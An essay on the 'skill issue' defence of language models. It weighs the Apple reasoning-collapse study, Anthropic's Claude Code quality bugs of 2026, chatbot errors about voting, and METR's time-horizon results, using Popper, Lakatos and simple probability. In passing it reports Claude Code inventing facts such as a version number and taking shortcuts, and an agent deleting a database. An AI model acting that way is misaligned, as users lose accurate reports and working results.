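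Lawsen also argued that the longer Hanoi solutions wouldn't fit. At about ten tokens per move, the answer alone takes roughly

$$10\,(2^N - 1) \text{ tokens}$$

Listing every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and the limit for Claude and DeepSeek was 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well.

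Both objections identify real artifacts, but they don't explain most of the collapse. In an earlier version of his comment, Lawsen assumed that a model would write out the whole list of moves again at every step of its reasoning. The models would then run out of room at six to eight disks, close to where they failed. Readers pointed out that the models don't work that way. The corrected calculation put the limit at 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen acknowledged that most models had failed before nine. He then suggested that they were stopping before they ran out of room. But stopping early would leave a correct list unfinished, and these lists contained wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues reported in a revised version of their paper that with eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40.

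Lawsen's retest has problems too. He said he couldn't afford enough trials for a proper statistical sample. He also changed the task by asking for a program instead of the moves. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model can write one from memory without being able to carry out the moves. Asking for a program is excellent advice for someone who only wants the puzzle solved, but a correct program doesn't refute a claim about carrying out a long procedure step by step.

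In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They said that the main findings still held because the models already mostly failed the river crossing at three pairs, which takes only 11 trips. They had also put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same point as without it. That result is the study's most direct evidence against the user-error reply, since it is hard to think of a more helpful prompt.

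"Collapse" may still be a misleading word for what happened on the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, however long the puzzle is. Its chance of a perfect solution is $0.99^{M}$ for $M$ moves:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A small, steady error rate therefore produces what looks like a sudden drop in accuracy, even though the model hasn't lost any ability at eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the failures by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero. It still failed at eight disks, doing worse than the 18.2% success rate it had with sampling. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but a model can still make errors at a steady rate at temperature zero. The river crossing is better evidence of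 a deeper weakness, because a model that made an error once in a hundred moves would complete 11 trips about 90% of the time.

Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let models work through the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that answer length was much less of an obstacle, but the models still ran into trouble at around eight disks. On river crossings that had a solution, the models handled more than 100 pairs.

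That success is compatible with Apple's result for three pairs, because the larger puzzle can be easier. A three-seat boat can't get more than five pairs across, so the puzzles with 100 pairs must have used a bigger boat. With a four-seat boat, the solution is a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and they repeat this until everyone is across. No such routine exists for three pairs with a two-seat boat.

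Apple's researchers had made two mistakes in designing the test, and their critics were right to point them out. But part of the finding still held after the corrections. The models of early 2025 were bad at carrying out long, exact procedures, even when given the method. Calling this a "fundamental" limit of reasoning went beyond the evidence, which came from four puzzles and a handful of models that were long out of date by the end of 2026.

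### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In March 2026 many programmers began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. They said it was ignoring instructions, taking bad shortcuts and making more mistakes on long jobs (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who posted an audit of her team's logs on 2 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that the logs covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, which are single actions by the agent, such as reading a file or running a command.

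Laurenzo's central claim was that Claude had stopped looking before it acted. These figures from the audit appear in vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*:

| Period in 2026 | Files read for each edit |
|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 |
| 8 March to 23 March | 2.0 |

By the end, one edit in three was to a file that Claude hadn't recently read. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* noted the irony that Claude had generated the audit. That is a reason to be careful with the audit's interpretations, but less so with its simple counts of reads and edits.

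Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had begun to hide Claude's reasoning from users, and hidden reasoning can look like missing reasoning in the logs. He also explained that Anthropic had lowered the default "effort", a setting for how much Claude reasons, from high to medium, and that users could change it back.

Some users had already tried changing the effort setting. Laurenzo wrote that no combination of settings had cured the behaviour. Nolan reported that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude "extremely sloppy". Cherny then looked at five transcripts from a user on the forum Hacker News. Posting as bcherny, he confirmed that every request had been sent at high effort, so the default setting wasn't the problem. Claude had made up facts,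 such as a version number, on exactly the turns where it had done no reasoning. Cherny suspected "adaptive thinking", a feature from February that lets the model decide how long to reason, and explained how to switch it off. One user said this made a huge difference, but another still got poor results.

A commenter in the same discussion accused Anthropic of telling users "they're holding it wrong" while quietly fixing the fault. Another pointed out that new data had reached Cherny between his two replies, so they needn't conflict. This kinder reading fits the evidence better, because Cherny asked for transcripts, read them, and published a finding that undercut his first explanation. But at least one internal change that could have caused the decline was live when, according to vibecodehq, he was asked directly and said he knew of none.

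Anthropic published its findings on 23 April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It named three causes:

- **The effort setting.** On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at high effort Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it on 7 April.
- **A caching bug.** Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the context, so that it can see why it made each change. From 26 March Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn. Claude carried on working without a record of why it had done things, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
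- **A changed instruction.** From 16 to 20 April, hidden instructions told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. One of Anthropic's tests later showed a 3% drop in quality.

The model's weights hadn't changed, and programmers who called the model directly through Anthropic's developer interface (the API) weren't affected. The faults were in the harness, so a defender who said the model was the same as before would have been correct, and so would a critic who said Claude Code had got worse.

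Only the effort setting gives the user-error reply any support. Anthropic had announced the change in a pop-up message and later made the setting easier to see, and users who raised it would have got more reasoning. But most people kept the default Anthropic had chosen, and Pro subscribers to the desktop app couldn't change it at all, according to Nolan. No setting fixed the caching bug, and ordinary use triggered it. Willison (2026), in a post about Anthropic's findings, counted 11 sessions he had left open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

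Anthropic's staff could honestly have said that Claude Code worked for them. Many used a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the caching bug during testing, so their experience was poor evidence about the version customers had. Anthropic also wrote that the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, which is believable because each change affected different people at different times.

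InfoQ judged that the symptoms in Laurenzo's audit "align closely" with the three causes, but the dates don't fit well. The caching bug arrived three days after the last period in the table, and the limit on words arrived two weeks after she posted the audit. Only the change to the effort setting came early enough to affect her results, but much of the fall in reading shows up in a period that began nearly three weeks before Anthropic lowered the default, and Laurenzo said that raising it again hadn't helped. Adaptive thinking, introduced on 9 February, fits the dates better, and Cherny had connected it with invented facts, but Anthropic did not list it among the causes. Laurenzo's team had also begun running many more sessions at once, so the work may have changed. The investigation proved that users had been right to complain, but it probably didn't explain all of their complaints.

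Some of the coverage was overstated. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, wrote that the company had at first implied that users were largely to blame. Cherny's replies were milder, though someone who had already tried maximum effort understandably took them as blame. The same article cites figures from the security company Veracode as evidence of the decline. Veracode found that the new Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, but the much older Opus 4.1 had done so in 51%, so the figures show hardly any change.

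### Anthropic's earlier bugs

Anthropic had faced similar complaints about Claude the previous summer. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which it published in September 2025, traced them to three bugs in the systems that run the model. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer contexts. The second occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third was a compiler error that could make the software drop the most probable next token from consideration.

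The misdirected requests show how such a bug can cause disputes between users. The bug at first misdirected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but after a routine change the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The system tended to keep sending the same person to the same server. One programmer could get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague with the same prompts got good ones, and the colleague would naturally suspect the programmer's prompts.

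The 2025 faults were in the servers and in the step that picks each token, and the 2026 faults were in the harness. Users could neither see nor fix them. Anthropic's own tests missed the problems both times, in 2025 partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company relied on users' reports to find the bugs, so telling those users to improve their prompts would have slowed the repair.

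Not every complaint of this kind is justified. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, and that OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release. People also notice more faults as they get used to a tool and give it harder work. Two confirmed cases at one company are a good reason to check the product before blaming the user, but they don't show that later complaints are justified.

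### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

Wrong answers about elections can keep someone from voting, and a person asking where to vote can hardly be expected to know how to prompt. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about the practicalities of voting were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged between 7% and 8%.

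Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. This is a version of the user-error reply, with the nonprofit as the user. It was a reasonable objection, because the public chatbot's harness may include instructions that the developer interface lacks, such as one to send voters to an official website. The last dispute shows how much such differences can matter, though in that case it was the developer interface that worked properly.

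Researchers had known for years that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as public chatbots. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* describes a test in January 2024 in which about 50 experts, including local election officials, judged how five models answered common election questions. The organisers used developer interfaces and acknowledged this difference.

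Putting the questions to the public chatbot would settle the matter, and the nonprofit said that it had done so and got comparable results. If that is right, the missing safeguards can't explain Claude's high error rate, and Anthropic's objection fails as a defence of the chatbot that voters use. However, the comparison rests on the nonprofit's own account and doesn't show what caused the errors. Claude may have relied on old training data or searched the web badly, for instance. Microsoft responded differently, saying that it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

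The errors in the developer interface would have mattered even if the public version of Claude had done much better, because other organisations build services on that interface. A local newspaper might use it for an election assistant, which could give a reader the wrong registration deadline. The newspaper could have tested the assistant and added safeguards, but the reader could not have known that any were missing.

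## How to test the reply in a particular case

The nonprofit could check Anthropic's objection to the voting test because Anthropic had blamed a specific difference between two versions of Claude. Many user-error replies contain no claim specific enough to check. For example, a defender says the prompt was bad, the critic writes a longer one and fails again, and the defender says the longer prompt was bad too. If the defender treats every failure as proof of misuse, no result could count against the model.

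### Popper's rules and the planet beyond Uranus

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. He also knew that people can always rescue a theory they like. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1934) listed the usual ways: adding a special assumption, changing a definition, doubting the experimenter, or doubting the theorist. He imagined someone explaining away a failed prediction "by blaming our inadequate mastery of the system". He was writing about systems of theory in physics, but the phrase also fairly describes the reply "skill issue".

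Popper accepted new assumptions if they made a theory easier to test, by ruling out more than it had before. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 astronomers looked there and found Neptune. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by assuming another planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. Both assumptions were legitimate, even though Vulcan doesn't exist, because astronomers could use them to work out where to look.

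"You should have said that the day comes first" is an assumption of this kind. It predicts that adding those words will correct the totals for other British files, which anyone can check. "Your prompt wasn't good enough" makes no testable prediction until somebody says what a good enough prompt would contain. Popper similarly held that anyone who doubts an experimenter's competence should answer with a counter-experiment.

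The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's standard too strict, because scientists don't abandon a good theory whenever a fact contradicts it. If a planet strays from its predicted path, an astronomer checks other assumptions, such as how the atmosphere bends light, before doubting the theory of gravity. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes over time. Each has a hard core of beliefs that its supporters won't give up and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. A programme is progressing if the adjustments lead to successful predictions of new facts. It is degenerating if they are only "cooked up after the event" to explain failures.

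Many defenders of language models hold a core belief that current models can do most routine work when people use them well. When a model fails, they adjust their assumptions about the prompt, the context, the settings or the version. Some critics hold a core belief that models only imitate patterns in text, and they explain each success by saying that the answer was in the training data. Either side can reasonably keep its core belief after one result that counts against it, but it has a problem if its explanations always come afterwards and never help it predict the next result.

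Lakatos thought people could honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, but he expected them to keep its record public. For a defender, that means counting the advice that failed as well as the advice that worked. He also wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes, which may take decades to produce results. That leniency makes sense for a research field, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide this week whether to trust a model with payroll.

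Popper's standard works better for a single case, but it needs adjusting because claims about language models are mostly about rates, and no series of failures strictly contradicts "this prompt works 90% of the time". So the defender has to say beforehand which results would be bad enough that they would give up the claim.

### Nine successes in ten

Suppose a model turns notes of a meeting into a list of who agreed to do what, and gets the list right 30% of the time. A defender says that the critic should have pasted in the names of the people present, and that this will raise the rate to 90%. If the defender is wrong, the names change nothing and the rate stays at 30%. The two of them try the new prompt on ten fresh sets of notes. If it succeeds $k$ times, the result favours the defender by a factor of

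$$\frac{0.9^k \times 0.1^{10-k}}{0.3^k \times 0.7^{10-k}} = \frac{3^k}{7^{10-k}}$$

| Successes in ten | What the result favours |
|---|---|
| 3 | No effect, by about 30,000 to 1 |
| 5 | No effect, by about 69 to 1 |
| 6 | No effect, by about 3 to 1 |
| 7 | The defender, by about 6 to 1 |
| 8 | The defender, by about 134 to 1 |
| 9 | The defender, by about 2,800 to 1 |

These factors multiply whatever odds a person started with. Someone who gave the defender a 1% chance of being right should raise that to about 97% after nine successes. So ten trials are enough when the predicted improvement is this large. A defender who promises an improvement from 80% to 85% would need far more trials.

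The calculation compares only two success rates, 30% and 90%. Six successes would count slightly against the defender, but a prompt that raised the rate to 60% would explain them much better than either of those rates. Nine successes favour 90% over 60% by only about 10 to 1, so they are much better evidence that the names help than of how much they help. The new notes might also be easier than the old ones. To rule that out, the two of them should run the original prompt on the same ten sets. If it also succeeds nine times, the names made no difference.

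Online, defenders usually do something quite different. They take the one set of notes that the critic posted and try again until the list comes out right. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the new prompt is useless, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

If the defender is right, at least one of the ten attempts is practically certain to produce a good answer. But a screenshot of one good answer is only about 1.03 times as likely if the defender is right as if the defender is wrong, so it is almost no evidence. Reporting all ten attempts would be much more informative. Nine successes would be good evidence that the names help with that set of notes, though perhaps not with others.

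The 97% figure assumes that the model sometimes gets these particular notes right with the original prompt, which may not be true. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model always gets the critic's notes wrong with the original prompt, even one success with the new prompt is evidence that the change helped. A defender can check by resending the original prompt ten times before trying the new one. Ten failures followed by a quick success would suggest that the new prompt made the difference in that case.

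METR's staff choose the harness and fix spurious failures on a small set of tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. A defender can do the same on a small scale by improving the prompt on the critic's example, then trying it unchanged on new cases.

### Clever Hans and prompts written with hindsight

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. When his trainer, Wilhelm von Osten, asked a question, Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner. Questioners who knew the answer moved very slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped. If the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong. Von Osten didn't know he was giving signals, so he was not a fraud.

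A defender who writes a prompt after seeing a failure can unintentionally give away the answer. Suppose a model overlooks a fee in a contract because the fee appears in a schedule after the signatures. The defender suggests the prompt "Read the whole contract carefully, including any schedules at the end," which sounds general but mentions schedules only because the fee was in one. The user who asked about fees had no way of knowing that. The same prompt may not help the model find a fee in another contract if it appears in a definition on page two.

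A defender who knows the answer can write a prompt that tells the model where in the contract to look. This is harder to detect than a prompt that states the answer, because the model is still reading the contract, and its answer would change if someone changed the fee in the schedule. Trying the defender's advice on contracts the defender hasn't seen would show whether it works generally.

Retries can also give the answer away if the person asking already knows it. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a model switches to one it hasn't yet tried whenever someone asks "Are you sure?" It will reach the right answer after three challenges at most. A defender who knows the answer will stop there and post the conversation, which will look as if the model corrected itself.

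Mike Caulfield's follow-up about the supposed photograph of Shirley Slade, which Willison shared, is better because it asks for the evidence on both sides and doesn't hint at the answer. But even a neutral follow-up looks better than it is if people send it only after wrong answers. Say a model is right 80% of the time, and a follow-up corrects 60% of its wrong answers but overturns 20% of its right ones. If a defender who knows the answers sends it only when the model is wrong, accuracy rises to 92%. A user who can't tell has to send it every time, and gets

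$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.76$$

The advice that rescued the defender's examples would leave that user slightly worse off than before.

Pfungst's remedy was to use questioners who didn't know the answers. For a language model, the defender can settle on a prompt and then let the critic choose new cases. Such a test may well show that the defender is right. The owners of Rico, a border collie, said that he knew more than 200 words. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues put the objects in a separate room so that the owner couldn't signal which one to pick, and Rico still fetched 37 out of 40 correctly.

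### What a fair reply needs

A defender who only wants to help can say "try pasting in the names," but one who wants to dismiss the complaint has to support all four claims in the reply, from the claim that a better method exists to the claim that the criticism fails.

The defender should name a specific change before testing it and say what result would count as failure. "Paste in the names, and it will get at least eight of your next ten right" does both. It also answers much of Glyph's objection to people who tell him to "just" use something else, because a test could show the advice is wrong. If the model gets only four right, the defender may suggest another change but should count the first as a failure. The test cases should resemble the critic's work, since a prompt that succeeds on short, tidy notes may fail on a transcript in which six people interrupt one another.

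The user must also have been able to make the change, given what they could have known at the time. Anyone who was at the meeting could have pasted in the names. But no customer could have fixed the bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning, and few people would guess which of forty equivalent wordings works. A setting buried in a menu is a borderline case. It supports the defender if the product explains what the setting does, but hardly does if people learn about it only from a stranger's reply to their complaint.

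The change must also be worth the time and money it takes. Pasting in ten names takes a few seconds, but if the model needed two pages on everybody's job, most people would rather write the list by hand.

The defender also has to answer the criticism that the critic made. The critic may have complained that the model confidently assigned a task to someone who wasn't at the meeting. The list of names may well prevent that error, but it won't stop the model from being just as confident when two people at the next meeting are called Sarah and it's unclear from the notes which one agreed to book the room.

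### What a critic should report

Popper also thought that critics needed "a reproducible effect" to overturn a theory, and that a few stray observations weren't enough. A language model's answers vary by chance, so the reproducible effect is usually a failure rate. Three failures in three attempts aren't conclusive, because a model that succeeds 60% of the time will fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. A model that succeeds 26% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. A critic shouldn't have to reproduce a serious accident, such as an agent deleting a database, to show that it mattered. But one deletion is weak evidence of how often an agent does this.

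A critic should give the model's exact name, the date, the settings, the full prompt and any attached files. The date matters because someone who reruns a March failure in November may be testing a different system under the same name.

Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, asked for similar records from people who report that language models have discovered new science. He complained that constant model updates prevent others from reproducing the results, and that researchers leave out transcripts and failed attempts. Experts can check a finished proof without a transcript, but they need one to see how much of the idea came from the human's prompts. A critic's transcript likewise lets readers see whether the prompt left out a fact. The critic also has to report successes, because nobody can work out a failure rate without them. Marcus and Davis didn't fully do this for GPT-3.

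The fault may also be in the task. METR checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish before it trusts a result, and sometimes has to repair the tasks. A critic can more simply ask whether a competent person could answer from the same text. Apple's researchers would have caught the impossible river crossings that way. If the text is confidential, the critic can build a similar example with invented names and see whether the model fails on that too.

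The broader a critic's claim, the more evidence it needs. A customer who writes "this assistant gave me the wrong deadline" needs only the conversation and the right deadline, but someone who writes "AI can't handle deadlines" needs to test several models, including good ones, and make a reasonable attempt at prompting them.

The broader claim should also be open to refutation. James Bennett meets this standard better than most critics. In *Let's talk about LLMs*, he predicts that language models won't make software developers ten times more productive because, as Fred Brooks argued, writing code is a small part of the job. If it takes a sixth of the time, as Brooks once suggested for planning purposes, then cutting it to zero makes the whole job only 1.2 times faster. A careful measurement of a tenfold gain would prove Bennett wrong. But he also expects any real breakthrough to be "sufficiently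 different from the current state of the art". Unless he says in advance which differences would count, he could say that any system that succeeds isn't the kind he was criticising.

### "Use the newest model"

Telling someone to use a newer model differs from other advice because it replaces the model they complained about. Suppose a model misread a contract in March, and a model released in November reads it correctly from the same prompt. The prompt was evidently good enough, so the newer model's success supports the complaint about the March model. If the newer model also succeeds on other contracts, that refutes a critic who said in March that language models would never read contracts reliably.

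Many critics fall between these two. If someone tests a model in March and writes in December that AI can't read contracts, "try the current model" is a fair reply, because the claim is about the present and the evidence is old. A commenter on Avdi Grimm's essay suspected that this is common among programmers who tried coding agents over a year ago, and Grimm agreed. If the better model was already on sale when the critic ran the test, switching to it was a change the critic could have made, and it matters whether they could have known about it and afforded it.

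Bennett calls this reply "flimsy" because defenders rarely give evidence for it, and says that "its repeated usage is self-discrediting".

Someone who declares a breakthrough after every release, whether or not there has been one, gives us no information about the latest model. But past exaggeration doesn't make the present claim false, and several real improvements can follow one another. Bennett's point is strongest against a defender who said after each release that the problem was finally gone.

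Bennett's better argument is that studies keep finding, across different models and versions, that benefits are uneven and software becomes less stable. If newer models made no difference to these findings, telling people to upgrade would be poor advice. But one of the two reports he relies on most, from the software research group DORA, did find a change. DORA reported that AI now increased the amount of software that teams deliver, "a key shift from last year", while releases remained less stable. So critics had to update their claims about AI's effect on speed, but not about its effect on stability.

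The best-known evidence that models have changed comes from METR's measurements of time horizons. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs a model on the tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself may need only a few minutes.

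METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If $b$ is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes a two-hour task 33% of the time, and a model with a 27-hour horizon completes it 93% of the time. The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so these percentages show only roughly how much the choice of model can matter.

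*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if the 27-hour horizon in the example should be 12 hours, the model would still complete the two-hour task about 86% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results from 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress.

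These results make "use the newest model" a strong reply when the complaint is about a self-contained programming task with a checkable answer. They support it less when the work depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design evaluations its researchers could use, and that its staff found none of them useful. Still, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

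Ordinary office work is harder for models than METR's tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real jobs at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts those internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google.

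A defender could say that missing context explains some of this gap, because METR's tasks come with everything needed to complete them and a request from a colleague often doesn't. That is plausible, but it is a different reply from "use the newest model" and needs its own test. The people at OpenAI and Google already had very good models and presumably knew how to use them.

The most direct way to test whether upgrading helps is to give similar people the same job with different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight hours. This was a small trial with one task, so the 1.8-fold speedup may not hold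 elsewhere. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the Fable 5 group was simply better at prompting.

Some defenders say the next model will fix the problem. That doesn't help someone who has the problem today, though a forecast with a date and a number can at least be tested. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and probably between 15 and 40. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked much too conservative, because METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but it comes from a new set of tasks, so it can't settle whether the forecast was right.
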